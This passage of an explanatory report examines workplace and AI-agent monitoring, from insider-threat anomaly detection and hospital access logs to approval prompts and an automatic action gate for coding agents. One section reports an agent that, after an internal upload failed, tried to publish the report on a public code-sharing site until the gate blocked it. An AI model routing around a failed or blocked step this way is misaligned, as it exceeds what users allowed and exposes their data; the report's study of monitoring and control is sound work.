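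Units where compliance was already higher gained more from the badges than units with lower compliance, which most needed to improve. In a conference abstract on the same research, Staats, Dai and colleagues (2015) similarly found larger gains in units with stronger social norms about hand-washing.

Nine units later stopped monitoring individuals. Their dispensers still counted uses but no longer recorded who used them, and compliance fell below its level before the badges were introduced. UCLA Anderson Review reports a drop from 35 uses a day before the study to 28.4 after the badges were removed. It also gives 28.4 as the pre-launch average in the main comparison, so one of the two figures may be an error, but the published abstract confirms that compliance fell below its pre-badge level.

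The researchers suggest that three years of monitoring had displaced the caregivers' own motivation to wash their hands. That would explain why compliance was worse than before once the badges were removed, though nobody measured motivation directly. An employer that watches its staff for a few months and then stops could see a similar decline.

These results show that recording can change behaviour without anomaly alerts when people know they are named in the record. The badges were hardly background logging, though, because staff wore them and could see from their launch that management cared about hand hygiene. The study also measured dispenser use rather than infections, which are the incidents that matter.

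### How software learns a normal pattern

Anomaly detection compares what happened with what normally happens. The software first reduces the log to features, which are numbers such as how many files an account sent in a day or how many computers it logged on to. It then estimates the usual range of each feature and scores each new day by how far its numbers fall outside those ranges.

Suppose that over 60 working days the sales manager's account sent between zero and six files a day, with a median of two, and sent fewer than five on 54 of those days. On Tuesday it sends five. That day could be scored by its difference from the median, which is three, or by its percentile, which is 90 because the account sent fewer files on 90 percent of the earlier days. On Wednesday the account sends 4,000 files. The difference jumps to 3,998, but the percentile rises only to 100. Percentiles keep one extreme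 day from dominating the scores, but they would rate seven files as just as unusual as 4,000.

The comparison group matters as much as the formula. Comparing an account with its own history reveals an unusual day. Comparing it with everyone else on the same day allows for events that affect the whole company, such as a quarterly deadline. Comparing it with people in the same job reveals someone who has always behaved differently from colleagues. *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity* (Senator, Goldberg and colleagues, 2013) tried all of these and got the best results from percentiles based on each user's own days.

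The simplest way for the software to combine the features is to treat them as independent and multiply their probabilities. If the manager sends five or more files on 10 percent of days and works after ten at night on 5 percent, the software calculates that she will do both on 0.5 percent of days. But if she always sends the month-end files late at night, she does both far more often than that, and the software will keep flagging a routine job.

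A Gaussian mixture model can handle such patterns. It describes ordinary days as several bell-shaped clusters, perhaps one for quiet days and one for month-ends, and estimates how densely ordinary days fall around any point x:

p(x) = w₁N₁(x) + w₂N₂(x) + … + wₖNₖ(x),

where each N is one cluster and each w is that cluster's share of all days. The lower p(x) is, the more anomalous the day. A late night with many files sits comfortably in the month-end cluster, while a late night with 4,000 files sits in none. Other methods look at order. They cut each person's activity into short sequences of events, count them, and look for people whose sequences resemble nobody else's.

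These methods measure how unusual activity is, not whether it is harmful. They can flag a new employee's innocent first week and miss an employee who has copied client files every Friday for a year, because the copying has become part of that employee's normal pattern. Senator and colleagues treated all the real activity in their data as legitimate, reasoning that malicious insiders were rare there. That was reasonable for a test, but a company that makes the same assumption risks training its software to treat an existing leak as normal.

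### Planted insiders among 5,500 employees

The researchers' data came from a real organisation they couldn't name, through a research programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. Software on the computers of about 5,500 people recorded logins, files, e-mails, instant messages, printing and browsing, at a rate of about 1,000 actions per person per day. A separate team of experts then added malicious activity to some of those people's records, modelled on real cases of sabotage, fraud and theft. The researchers learned which activity had been added only after they had submitted their results.

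About 0.08 percent of user-days (one person's activity on one day) contained planted malicious activity. The best detector had an area under the curve of 0.979, which means it had a 97.9 percent chance of ranking a randomly chosen malicious user-day as more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary one.

On average, a malicious user-day would still rank as less anomalous than 2.1 percent of ordinary ones, or about 115 people a day among 5,500 employees.

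Senator and colleagues also report that planted activity was 65 times as common among the 50 most suspicious user-days as in the data as a whole (a lift of 65). That is a rate of 5.2 percent, compared with 0.08 percent overall, so two or three of the 50 were malicious and the rest were false alarms. The researchers described the system as not yet ready for deployment.

In *Insider Threat Detection in PRODIGAL* (2017), Goldberg, Young and colleagues continued the work with 16 months of data and 54 planted cases of 28 kinds. They combined dozens of detectors into one ranked list, because an analyst can't work from 40 lists at once. The combined list came within 5 percent of the best single detector, which matters because a company wouldn't know beforehand which detector would be best. It also beat the detectors the team had designed for particular kinds of wrongdoing, so general signs of unusual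 behavior can be useful against schemes nobody has thought of.

The test still differs from real use. Each planted case lasted at most a month, but about a third of known insider cases take longer to develop. Goldberg and colleagues also point out that they couldn't measure the true false-alarm rate or miss rate, because nobody knew whether any of the real employees were doing something wrong. The test would have counted a real thief at the top of the list as a false alarm.

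Neither paper shows that anomaly alerts reduced incidents at the organisation. Both test only whether software can identify the activity it is meant to flag. The planted insiders existed only in the records, so no response to an alert could have stopped them.

### The load on reviewers

Someone has to read what the software flags. If an investigator spends an hour on each of Senator and colleagues' 50 most suspicious user-days, she will find two or three malicious ones, or about one for every 19 hours of reading. An hour is not long to review a day of around 1,000 actions, and her attention will probably slip after the first dozen turn out to be innocent.

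The restaurant managers had much less to review. Restaurant Guard flagged suspected theft in about 13 percent of the weeks that servers worked, so a manager with 15 or 16 servers would typically have about two names to check each week. This was manageable because theft was common and the software reported only the obvious cases. A security team looking for rare harm faces the base-rate problem described in the previous section, where even a good check produces mostly false alarms.

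An organization can raise the alert threshold, as NCR did, and accept that it will miss more incidents. This is reasonable for petty theft by waiters, because a waiter who steals regularly will eventually do something blatant enough to trigger an alert, but not for an AI agent that might delete a database in a single action.

A security team can also group its alerts. An insider who spends three weeks collecting files may produce 15 suspicious days, and the investigator needs only one near the top of her list to find the rest. Goldberg and colleagues note that their detectors could support an investigation this way even where they ranked most of the malicious days poorly. The team should therefore count how many cases produce at least one alert that someone reads, as well as how many individual actions its software catches.

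An employer can also add a second check between the software and the investigator. If 5.2 percent of the software's alerts point to malicious activity, a second check that raised this share tenfold would make about half of the remaining alerts correct. But the second check needs information that the first didn't have. Senator and colleagues mention personnel records, organisation charts, project assignments and working hours as context that explains why odd behaviour may be innocent. An employer can thus spare its investigators some false alarms by collecting more personal data about everyone, but this reduces trust and causes resentment.

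### What changes when the logged activity is an agent's

In all three field studies, people changed their behavior because they knew about the monitoring or had received a warning. AI agents don't respond this way, so passive logging can reduce the harm they do only if someone uses the log to fix the fault, or if the people instructing the agents become more careful.

The benefit from repairs is easy to estimate. Suppose a fault causes h harmful runs a day. The company would otherwise discover and fix it after D days, but with alerts it does so after d days. The alerts then prevent

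h × (D − d)

harmful runs. If a fault causes 10 harmful runs a day and customers would have complained after a month, an alert that leads to a repair within three days prevents 270. An alert that sits unread for four weeks and then takes two days to act on prevents none. For a harm that happens only once the answer is also zero, because the alert arrives after the damage.

Anomaly detection has some advantages with agents. A company with 10,000 runs a day soon has plenty of examples of ordinary work, and copies of the same agent doing the same job can be compared with one another. But the normal pattern can change overnight. A new model may open twice as many files for the same task, so every run looks unusual until the software has learned the new pattern. Conversely, if an agent has sent customer addresses to the wrong supplier since its first day, the software treats this as normal and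 raises no alert.

Agents also distort the baselines for people. If the sales manager's agent reads 300 files at three in the morning under her account, software that has learned her habits will flag her. The software therefore needs separate baselines for her and her agent.

None of the agent tests by Zhang and colleagues, Nian and colleagues, Anthropic or OpenAI measures the effect of passive logging alone on incidents. OpenAI's monitor comes closest, but OpenAI had no comparable group of unmonitored coding sessions. The others tested systems that block actions instead of only logging them.

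### A trial that would isolate the effect

A company could test whether logs and alerts reduce incidents by randomly assigning its teams to three conditions. In the first, the system would record every run in an archive that nobody could open during the trial. In the second, staff could open the logs when they learned of a problem, but would get no alerts. In the third, they would also get anomaly alerts and have to investigate each one within a fixed time. The difference in incident rates between the first two conditions would show the effect of accessible logs, and the difference between the last two would show the added effect of alerts that staff must investigate.

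The sealed archive makes it possible to count incidents in teams without usable logs. NCR did something similar for the restaurants when it ran its software over their old till records. After the trial, reviewers who didn't know which condition each team was in would judge all the runs by the same method. This would keep the count of incidents independent of the alerts, just as Olken's engineers worked independently of the auditors.

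Every team would keep the same gates on its most dangerous actions, because no company should let an agent delete live data for the sake of a trial. Employees in all three conditions would get the same explanation of what the system records. Otherwise the trial would mix the effect of repairing agents with the effect of making managers more careful. A company could measure the effect on managers by separately randomising who gets the explanation.

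Such a trial would have to be large. If 0.1 percent of runs are harmful and alerts halve that rate, the company would need about 47,000 runs in each condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. It would need about 65,000 if the reviewing method caught only about 73 percent of harmful runs, as the tuned selective system in the Purdue test did. Three groups of that size amount to about 20 days of work for the hypothetical company.

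Reading all 195,000 runs would take a person about 13,000 hours at four minutes each. If a model screened them first and wrongly flagged 5.9 percent of the harmless ones, people would have to check around 11,500 flagged runs. That would take nearly 770 hours, or a month's work for about five people. They would also need to read a random sample of the unflagged runs, in case the model missed more harm in one condition than in another.

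These figures hold only if each run is independent, but runs in the same team share instructions, tools and faults. The company would therefore need many teams. Extending a trial of six teams from one month to six months would add runs without adding much information. The company would also have to keep each repair within the team that found the fault until the trial ended, which would be hard to justify for a serious fault. A staggered start, as in the restaurants, would make this easier to accept. Every team would begin with sealed logs and switch to alerts on a randomly drawn date, so no team would go without alerts permanently.

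## Do checks slow the work down?

Background logging delays nobody. A check that can stop an action makes the agent wait, and often a person too. The four usual arrangements divide the waiting differently:

| Arrangement | Who waits | What a false positive costs |
|---|---|---|
| An approval prompt for every action | The agent waits at every step, and a person keeps breaking off other work to answer | An interruption, many times a day, since nearly all the prompts are about harmless actions |
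| Prompts for high-risk actions only | The agent waits at a few steps | An interruption, or a stalled run if the person is away |
| An automatic gate | The agent waits while software decides | A second attempt by the agent, and occasionally a question to a person |
| Review after the fact | Nobody, while the work is going on | A reviewer's time, and perhaps an innocent employee's time answering questions |

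Suppose the sales manager's agent needs eight actions to prepare and send her customer list, and each takes about a minute. If she sits at her desk and answers each prompt in ten seconds, the prompts add 80 seconds. If she is in a meeting and looks at her screen every twenty minutes, the agent completes one action each time she looks, and the eight-minute job takes about two hours and forty minutes. If only two of the actions required prompts, it would take about forty minutes. A gate that took two seconds per action would add 16 seconds whether or not she was there.

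These timings are invented, but they show that most of the delay comes from the person's absence, so approval prompts are a bigger problem the longer an agent works alone. Anthropic reports that Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, leaves research agents running overnight and has engineers review the finished code in the morning. An agent that needed approval at 2 a.m. would do nothing until the engineers arrived.

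### Why people stop reading prompts

Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of its permission prompts (93 percent in an earlier Anthropic article), and Anthropic concludes that many users click by reflex. The approval rate alone doesn't prove this, because at the hypothetical company, where one action in 8,000 is harmful, a perfectly attentive person would approve almost 99.99 percent of actions.

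Users are much more critical of Claude's plans and reject 39 percent of them, so they do read some of what the agent shows them. But a developer may reject a plan just because she wants the program built another way, so the gap between 39 and 3 percent doesn't measure how alert people are to danger.

The settings people choose are better evidence that they tire of permission prompts. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off, and that 62 percent of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for system commands. By June 2026, about 48 percent of active command-line users had written rules that let the agent run practically any command without asking. The share of users who write rules for commands was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

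Too many prompts weaken the check in two ways. First, after a hundred harmless prompts, a person has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless too, and reading it takes as much effort as before, so they are less likely to read it carefully. Second, people set up rules to skip the prompts, and a rule that skips harmless ones can also skip dangerous ones. For example, a developer who allows all Python commands so that the agent can run tests without interruption has also allowed it to run a Python script that deletes a database.

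### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command

To measure how well people check commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the command did no damage. Auto mode's classifier, the model that decides whether to allow or block commands, judged the same commands.

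The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent. The gate stopped 937, or 89 percent. Subtraction gives the full breakdown:

| | The gate blocked it | The gate allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| The tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| The tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The gate missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only six of those. Putting a tester behind the gate would therefore have raised the detection rate from 89.0 to 89.6 percent, but it would also have added the waiting that prompts involve.

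Testers also did worse as sessions went on, stopping about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The gate's rate stayed flat. This pattern is consistent with approval fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the moment of the swap at random. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been quicker and less careful people.

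The company was testing its own product, and the testers had little to lose. A developer who could destroy a week of her own work would probably read more carefully, and she would recognise the names of her own servers. But people tend to take more care when they know they are being evaluated. It's hard to say which effect is larger, so 13.6 percent is a poor estimate of how often real developers catch such commands.

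The commands may also have been easier for the gate to catch than real mistakes. They were clearly dangerous, and because they were swapped into a session, they may have had less to do with the task. In an earlier test, the gate missed 17 percent of real overeager actions.

Anthropic also gives no false-positive rate for either side of this comparison. The rate matters because a tester who refused everything would have caught every dangerous command. The gate probably didn't reach 89 percent by blocking too much, since it wrongly blocked only 0.4 percent of real actions in the earlier test.

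Despite these doubts, real developers would have to be more than six times as good as the testers to match the gate on commands like these. The study is strong evidence that people clicking through prompts are a weak check. A company that prompts only for high-risk actions may still have this problem, because even testers who had seen few prompts missed about 83 percent of the dangerous commands. It should at least make its rare prompts look different from routine ones and state the consequence, for example that the agent is about to send 4,000 customer records to a server it has never used.

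### Less harm and more code?

The tester study used staged danger. To study real use, Anthropic looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. Using the harm and authorisation scores described earlier, a model found serious harm that nobody had explicitly requested in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. The rate of such unrequested harm was higher with manual approval at every level of severity.

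These are shares of flagged sessions, and the software may not flag both kinds of session equally readily. Suppose people ran 100,000 sessions in each mode, and 24 in each did serious unrequested harm. If the software flagged 381 of the manual sessions and 1,000 of the auto mode sessions, the shares would be 6.3 and 2.4 percent, even though both modes were equally safe. This could happen if, for instance, an attempt that the gate had blocked looked suspicious enough to flag. People may also use the two modes for different work. Comparing harm in random samples of all sessions would remove the problem of uneven flagging, but not the problem of different work.

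Anthropic also reports that, among its Team and Enterprise customers, people who use auto mode submit about 25 percent more pull requests, which are sets of code changes sent to colleagues for review. But these people chose auto mode, and developers who already produce a lot of code, or who work on tasks that an agent handles well, have more reason to choose it. Nobody can tell, therefore, how much of the 25 percent comes from the gate. The restaurant study in the previous section avoided this problem because the installation team's schedule determined when each restaurant got its software.

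The number of pull requests is also an imperfect measure of finished work, because someone can split one change into several pull requests, and a colleague has to read each one. If the agent no longer waits for approval but its code waits two days for a reviewer, the company has moved the delay from approval to review.

The comparison also depends on what people did before. The gate removes interruptions for someone who answered every prompt. It adds a small delay to the quarter of sessions that would otherwise start with the prompts off, but it also gives them a check they would not have had.

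The studies therefore support a narrower conclusion than Anthropic's claim that auto mode matched or beat manual review on every measure. The gate stops far more obvious dangers than a person who clicks through prompts, and it saves that person the clicking. It is less certain that the gate reduces harm in everyday use, and the gain in output could be much smaller than 25 percent or absent. No one tested the gate against slow, careful review by someone who knows the system. Anthropic still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems that customers depend on). It also concedes in its earlier article that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who already checks every action carefully.

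### What happens after a block

A blocked agent usually looks for a safer way, and it is instructed not to work around the block. In one case inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The gate blocked the attempt, and the system asked the user what to do next. A mistaken block usually causes less delay, only a single retry according to Anthropic.

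The fallback to a person comes after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Wrong blocks will cluster in practice, so they will trigger it more often than if they were independent. An agent whose task requires a server that nobody has listed as trusted, for example, may run into the same rule three times within a minute. If wrong blocks were independent and affected 0.4 percent of actions, an agent would need about 5,000 actions to reach twenty, and three in a row would almost never happen.

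The system can fall back on asking a person only if someone is there. In a run without a user interface, such as a job that starts automatically at night, Anthropic has the system end the run instead. A few wrong blocks can then keep the agent from doing the rest of the night's work.

The gate adds limited delay because many actions skip the classifier and most of the others need only its quick first decision, a single yes-or-no token. When the classifier checks an action a second time, it reads almost the same text, so the system can reuse most of the processing. Anthropic does not report the delay in seconds. The delay will grow when an agent delegates part of a task to another agent, because the classifier checks the handover in both directions.

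Anthropic describes the extra tokens per action as a small number. It stopped charging for them on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans on 7 August 2026. Enterprise and API customers still paid then, but Anthropic planned to drop their charge too. A company that builds its own gate has to pay for the tokens. The Purdue researchers' selective system used about 14,600 tokens per run.

At one customer, the payroll company Gusto, about 10 percent of sessions since mid-May had included at least one block by the gate. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the gate is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks. But the figure doesn't show how many of the blocks were right, or how long the agents took to recover from the wrong ones.

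### Emergency access in hospitals

Hospitals have long reviewed access to records after the fact, because a doctor often can't wait for permission. Rostad's doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), explains that care is too unpredictable for strict access rules, and that in a crisis having the information matters more than privacy. Many hospitals therefore let staff open a restricted record at once if they give a reason, a practice known as "breaking the glass". The American Medical Association's *Are “Break-the-Glass” functions required for employee EHR access?* notes that hospitals can also require outside users to give a clinical reason, and describes how a security or compliance employee then tracks each access.

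This works as long as exceptions are rare. Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the access logs of a hospital that relied heavily on such exceptions and found them too frequent and widespread to count as exceptions. The log was so large, and so many of the recorded reasons were ready-made or uninformative, that nobody could feasibly audit it for misuse. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a Norwegian study in which about 45 percent of users had authorised their own access, opening roughly half of 100,000 patient records.

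Very few of these exceptions are emergencies. *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal* (Hystad, 2014), a Norwegian master's thesis on access to patient records, distinguishes emergency access from a general exception for legitimate work that the normal rules do not cover. It reports Rostad's count for eight hospitals in central Norway, where staff in one month used the general exception 54,096 times, for 17 percent of all record openings, and emergency access 67 times.

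At the hospital trust Hystad studied, staff used exceptions to the normal access rules 33,577 times in August and September 2013, and only 180 of these uses were for emergency access. The most common reason was internal control or quality assurance, with 10,031 uses, followed by enquiries from a clinician treating the patient. Secretaries used exceptions about 20 times each on average, and senior doctors fewer than eight times. Much of this use was for office work that the normal rules should have allowed.

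At five minutes each, checking whether those 33,577 accesses were justified would take about 2,800 hours, or two months of full-time work for eight people. *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, a thesis from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, likewise concludes from simulations that a complete audit of such logs is unfeasible at a large hospital, where even checking a few percent of the entries would be a very large job.

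The stated reasons didn't help reviewers much. Hystad cites a project at an Oslo hospital in which a third of the most frequent users picked a reason from the list without making a conscious choice. *Styring og kontroll av tilgang til helseopplysninger i elektroniske pasientjournaler*, a report by Norway's auditor general, Riksrevisjonen, describes tests at four hospital trusts in 2014. The record systems accepted any word or single character as a reason. None of the trusts checked its logs systematically on its own initiative, so Riksrevisjonen judged that discovering snooping would be almost a matter of chance.

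Using the exceptions also took staff time and made them uncomfortable. Users on Hystad's panel complained of too many keystrokes and of feeling mistrusted, as if they were doing something illegal. The panel had only 13 users in its final round, and they barely agreed on which problems mattered most. But the trust had already given staff wider normal access than it wanted, partly because staff found the exceptions cumbersome. Developers who write blanket permissions for their agents are responding to a similar nuisance.

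Review after the fact can even hold up legitimate work. In two Norwegian surveys that Hystad cites, 5 percent and 15 percent of respondents said the log had deterred them from reading information they should have read for their work. When a nurse avoids a patient's record for fear of an investigation, the patient is worse off even though no system blocked access.

Software can take over some of the reading. Hystad describes a pilot in Oslo in which software scored 7.3 million record openings for unusual patterns. It gave 150 of them an especially high score, and managers followed up 29. That is a manageable load, but the software may also have missed a lot, since 14 to 18 percent of staff in surveys admitted having opened a record without a professional reason at some point.

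Hospitals could also reduce the number of exceptions. Rostad and Edsberg used the informative reasons in the log to work out which needs the normal rules should cover. The AMA recommends that hospitals stop requiring a break-the-glass step for the records of all patients who are also employees, and keep it only for those who ask for the extra protection. A company whose staff can override a gate could reduce overrides by counting them by reason and changing the rules behind the most common ones.

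Letting an AI agent override the gate on its own and explain afterwards would be riskier. A secretary finds it tedious to type a reason, which discourages at least some unnecessary access, but an agent can produce a fluent reason for every action with almost no effort. Reviewers would get a log full of plausible explanations, and they would read the ones for exports and deletions too late to stop them.

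## What does broad monitoring cost employees?

Reviewing logs afterward doesn't delay anyone, but employees still work knowing that someone may read the record. Since the 1980s, psychologists have studied how this affects people, usually under the name electronic performance monitoring, which covers practices from counting keystrokes to recording phone calls. Two research teams have pooled the results of many studies in meta-analyses to estimate the average effect.

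Ravid, Tomczak and colleagues (2022) pooled 94 independent samples with 23,461 people. They found no evidence that monitoring improves performance, but found more stress among monitored workers. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance*, pooled 70 samples and also examined job satisfaction and counterproductive work behaviour (deliberately breaking an organisation's norms, for example by loafing, wasting resources or humiliating colleagues).

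| Outcome | Samples | People (approximate) | Correlation with monitoring | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | 16 | 3,258 | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 |
| Stress | 34 | 8,194 | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 |
| Performance | 32 | 9,497 | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 |
| Counterproductive behaviour | 11 | 2,815 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 |

A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and zero means the two things don't rise or fall together. So on average, monitored people are slightly less satisfied and slightly more stressed, break the rules slightly more, and perform no better.

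The size of the stress effect depends on the analysis. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the first analysis, covered 73 samples and 17,512 people. It found that surveillance had a correlation of 0.19 with stress (0.15 to 0.23) and 0.05 with performance (−0.01 to 0.12). The two teams searched much of the same literature, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than if they had drawn on separate studies.

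### How large is a correlation of 0.11?

Monitoring could account for about 1 percent of the differences in stress between people, a figure that comes from squaring the correlation. A small shift in average stress can still affect many people at the extreme.

Suppose a company monitors 2,000 employees, stress follows a bell curve, and the correlation is entirely causal. If 10 percent of comparable unmonitored staff were stressed enough to need help, about 14 percent of the monitored staff would be, or roughly 90 extra people. The ends of the confidence interval give a range of about 40 to 150. Siegel and colleagues add that many employees are monitored for hours a day over many years, so even a small effect may matter in the long run.

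The effects also differ widely between studies. For stress, Siegel and colleagues estimate that the true effect varies with a standard deviation of 0.18, which is larger than the average effect. If the effects follow a bell curve, monitoring would be associated with lower stress in about a quarter of settings. For performance, the average is near zero and the standard deviation is 0.10, so monitoring could come with gains in some workplaces and losses in others. *Electronic Monitoring at Work* (König, 2024), a review by one of the same researchers, suggests that the effects look modest because opposing ones may offset each other.

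Siegel and colleagues did not study trust or commitment to the employer. Kalischko and Riedl (2021) covered both in *Electronic Performance Monitoring in the Digital Workplace*, but they counted studies instead of pooling the results. Five studies found that monitoring reduced trust, three found that it increased trust, and one found no effect. For commitment, nine results were negative, one was positive and four showed no effect. A count like this gives a study of 50 people as much weight as a study of 5,000, so it roughly indicates the direction of an effect but not its size. For job satisfaction, the count leans the opposite way from the meta-analysis, with five positive results and three negative.

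### Does monitoring cause the stress?

The evidence that monitoring causes stress is weaker than it appears from the summary figures. When Siegel and colleagues separated the stress studies by setting, the correlation between monitoring and stress was 0.00 (−0.11 to 0.10) in the 13 laboratory samples and 0.16 (0.10 to 0.23) in the 21 field samples.

Nearly all the laboratory studies in the meta-analysis were experiments, in which the researchers decided who would be monitored. Only three studies were experiments in a real workplace. Since nearly all the field studies compared people who already worked under different amounts of monitoring, the link with stress comes mostly from studies that can't rule out other causes.

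One plausible explanation is that the laboratory is too artificial to produce the effect. In one study, undergraduates put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes, and nobody's job or pay depended on how they did. Siegel and colleagues lean towards this explanation and think laboratory studies underestimate the effect.

But some of the stress in the field studies may also come from the job itself, not from monitoring. Employers can most easily monitor simple, repetitive work, which gives people little control over their day and may be stressful with or without monitoring. This is a serious problem for the many field studies that took place in call centres. A monitored call centre agent would show more stress than an unmonitored accountant, but monitoring might explain little of the difference.

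Rule-breaking could even be the cause of monitoring. An employer that has just discovered thefts is more likely to install monitoring, and a survey taken a month later would find both monitoring and theft. All but one of the samples for rule-breaking came from the field, and the studies always measured it through reports by employees or their coworkers.

Researchers could settle much of this by surveying staff about stress before and after each start date in a staggered introduction of monitoring, like the one in the restaurants.

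### Openness, intrusiveness and purpose

Some kinds of monitoring seem to do more harm than others. In the 2020 version of their analysis, Ravid and colleagues separately pooled studies comparing one form of monitoring with another. "Attitudes" here combines measures such as satisfaction, commitment and a sense of fair treatment.

| Feature of the monitoring | Correlation with attitudes | Other correlations |
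|---|---|---|
| Employees know more about it | 0.24 | 0.38 with satisfaction, 0.37 with feeling supported |
| Employees have more control over it | 0.24 | 0.26 with fairness, −0.15 with a sense of invaded privacy |
| It is more invasive | −0.17 | −0.22 with autonomy, −0.22 with performance |

However, openness barely changed whether people felt that their privacy had been invaded (−0.08, with an interval from −0.20 to 0.03). Employees who know what their employer records may feel better treated and still dislike being recorded. Only two studies had tested whether openness reduced stress, too few for a pooled estimate. Kalischko and Riedl are more hopeful about stress, citing five studies in which fully announcing the monitoring reduced its effect.

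Results also varied with the stated purpose of the monitoring. Attitudes were worse when the purpose was appraisal, loss prevention or profit (−0.20, with an interval from −0.38 to −0.03). They were very slightly better when the purpose was safety or keeping administrative records (0.05), but that figure comes from only three samples. Monitoring for safety or administration was also associated with better performance of the main task (0.20), while monitoring without any stated reason was not (−0.05). An employer that records everything because storage is cheap, and plans to find a use for it later, is monitoring without a stated reason.

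Siegel and colleagues found no clear difference by the purpose of monitoring, though there were few studies and the intervals were wide. The correlation between monitoring and stress was 0.27 when the system gave people feedback and −0.02 when it didn't. This may again reflect the difference between laboratory and field studies, because all 11 samples without feedback came from laboratories and three of the four with feedback came from the field. The result is therefore weak evidence for keeping the data from staff.

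Monitoring had a correlation of −0.25 with job satisfaction when employees had performance targets, compared with −0.08 when they didn't, but only two samples had targets. This comparison is the closest the analysis comes to examining monitoring data used for reward and punishment, because employers often back targets with bonuses or the threat of dismissal.

Logging employees' work for later review doesn't appear to be less stressful than observing it live. In the 2020 analysis, the correlation with stress was 0.18 for continuous data collection and 0.21 for collection that was periodic or stored for later viewing, too close to tell apart. Employees can worry at any time about a reviewer opening a log, even though they may not notice when it happens. Attitudes did look better with delayed viewing (0.00 compared with −0.22), though the intervals overlap.

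Employees' reactions to monitoring also depend on who can see the data. In *Who's watching you?*, Wolff, Niessen and colleagues (2025) asked people to react to descriptions of monitoring at work. The 886 participants felt a greater invasion of privacy, more anxiety about being evaluated, and less acceptance when managers had access to the data, according to *How social context can change perceptions of electronic performance monitoring* (2025), a summary from FAU, the German university where the study originated. The wider social setting of the workplace had only a limited influence. Participants were guessing how they would feel, but the result fits the case for restricting a security log to a few investigators.

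### Hidden tricks, lost responsibility and resistance

Several experiments suggest why monitoring so often fails to improve work. *The Transparency Paradox* (Bernstein, 2012) studied a huge mobile phone factory in China where managers could see every production line. Workers had found faster ways to do their jobs but hid them whenever a manager came near, because following the official method was easier than explaining a better one. When Bernstein had curtains put around a few of the lines, their output rose by roughly 10 to 15 percent.

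Managers could no longer see how the workers behind the curtain made the phones, but they could still count the finished ones. This is close to auditing what matters instead of watching everything. However, the experiment covered only a few lines in one factory, and the workers behind the curtain knew they were getting special treatment.

*Stripped of Agency* (Thiel, Bonner and colleagues, 2023) studied rule-breaking through a survey of employees and an experiment in which some participants were told they were being monitored and then had a chance to cheat. The monitored participants cheated more. The researchers suggest that people who are watched feel less in control of their own actions, and so shift some of the moral responsibility to whoever is in charge. People who thought they were treated fairly were less likely to do this. Because the researchers chose who was monitored, the experimental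 result can't be explained by employers introducing monitoring in response to misconduct.

This seems to contradict the restaurant and hospital studies, in which alerts and warnings reduced misconduct. Those interventions may have worked because they targeted a particular act and told people that someone could detect it. A waiter who knows that the till can detect moved sodas has a concrete reason to stop moving them. A general sense of being watched gives no such reason, and may still weaken people's sense that honesty is their own responsibility. None of the studies discussed here tested this explanation directly.

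Schlund and Zitek (2024), in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy and increased resistance*, compared monitoring by algorithms with monitoring by people in four experiments with nearly 1,200 participants in total. In two of them, participants thought up ideas while either a person or an algorithm supposedly monitored and evaluated them. Those under the algorithm criticised the monitoring more and performed worse. In another experiment, participants who imagined working in a call centre felt less autonomous and more inclined to resist when the monitor was an algorithm instead of a person. The effect was smaller if the algorithm was meant to help them improve instead of judging them.

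This result is directly relevant to continuous surveillance, which relies on software for most of the reading. The sessions were short and the participants had no career at stake, so it is hard to know how long the resentment would last in a real job.

Monitoring can also lead employees to concentrate on the monitored parts of their work and neglect the rest, as earlier research cited by Siegel and colleagues found. ABC News' *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways* (2026) describes the experience of Lannie Duong, a pharmacist who adjusted medication for patients with conditions such as diabetes and heart disease, often through interpreters. Her employer tracked the length of her calls and appointments, and asked in her evaluations why she took so long. She says she felt hopeless and not trusted, and went on medical leave. This is one person's account, but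 it shows how measuring time can penalise careful work, because extra minutes with an interpreter are easier to count than the dosing mistakes they may prevent.

### What employers gain

Employers have reasons for monitoring that its average effect on stress does not refute. Siegel and colleagues list the usual ones: productivity, protecting the organisation's resources and secrets, protection from legal liability, and employees' safety and development. The evidence for these reasons varies a lot.

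Monitoring to protect money and data has the best support, because the restaurant reports and the hospital's warning e-mails both reduced misconduct. Each intervention targeted a specific kind of wrongdoing.

A safety system can also be narrow. Siegel and colleagues give the example of a location device that an employer uses only to find people after an accident. The same device could report every coffee break, and an employee would have a hard time telling how hers was being used. The 2020 analysis by Ravid and colleagues found better task performance under safety and administrative monitoring, but it didn't measure whether anyone was safer.

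Monitoring can also be fairer to honest staff. When money disappears from a till that six people use, all six are suspects, and a record of each transaction can clear the five who didn't take it. A record can also help someone whose work goes unnoticed. Kalischko and Riedl imagine an employee whose motivation rises because the document system lets his supervisor see, for the first time, how much editing he does. Of the six studies they count on motivation, three found a positive effect, two found a negative effect and one found no effect.

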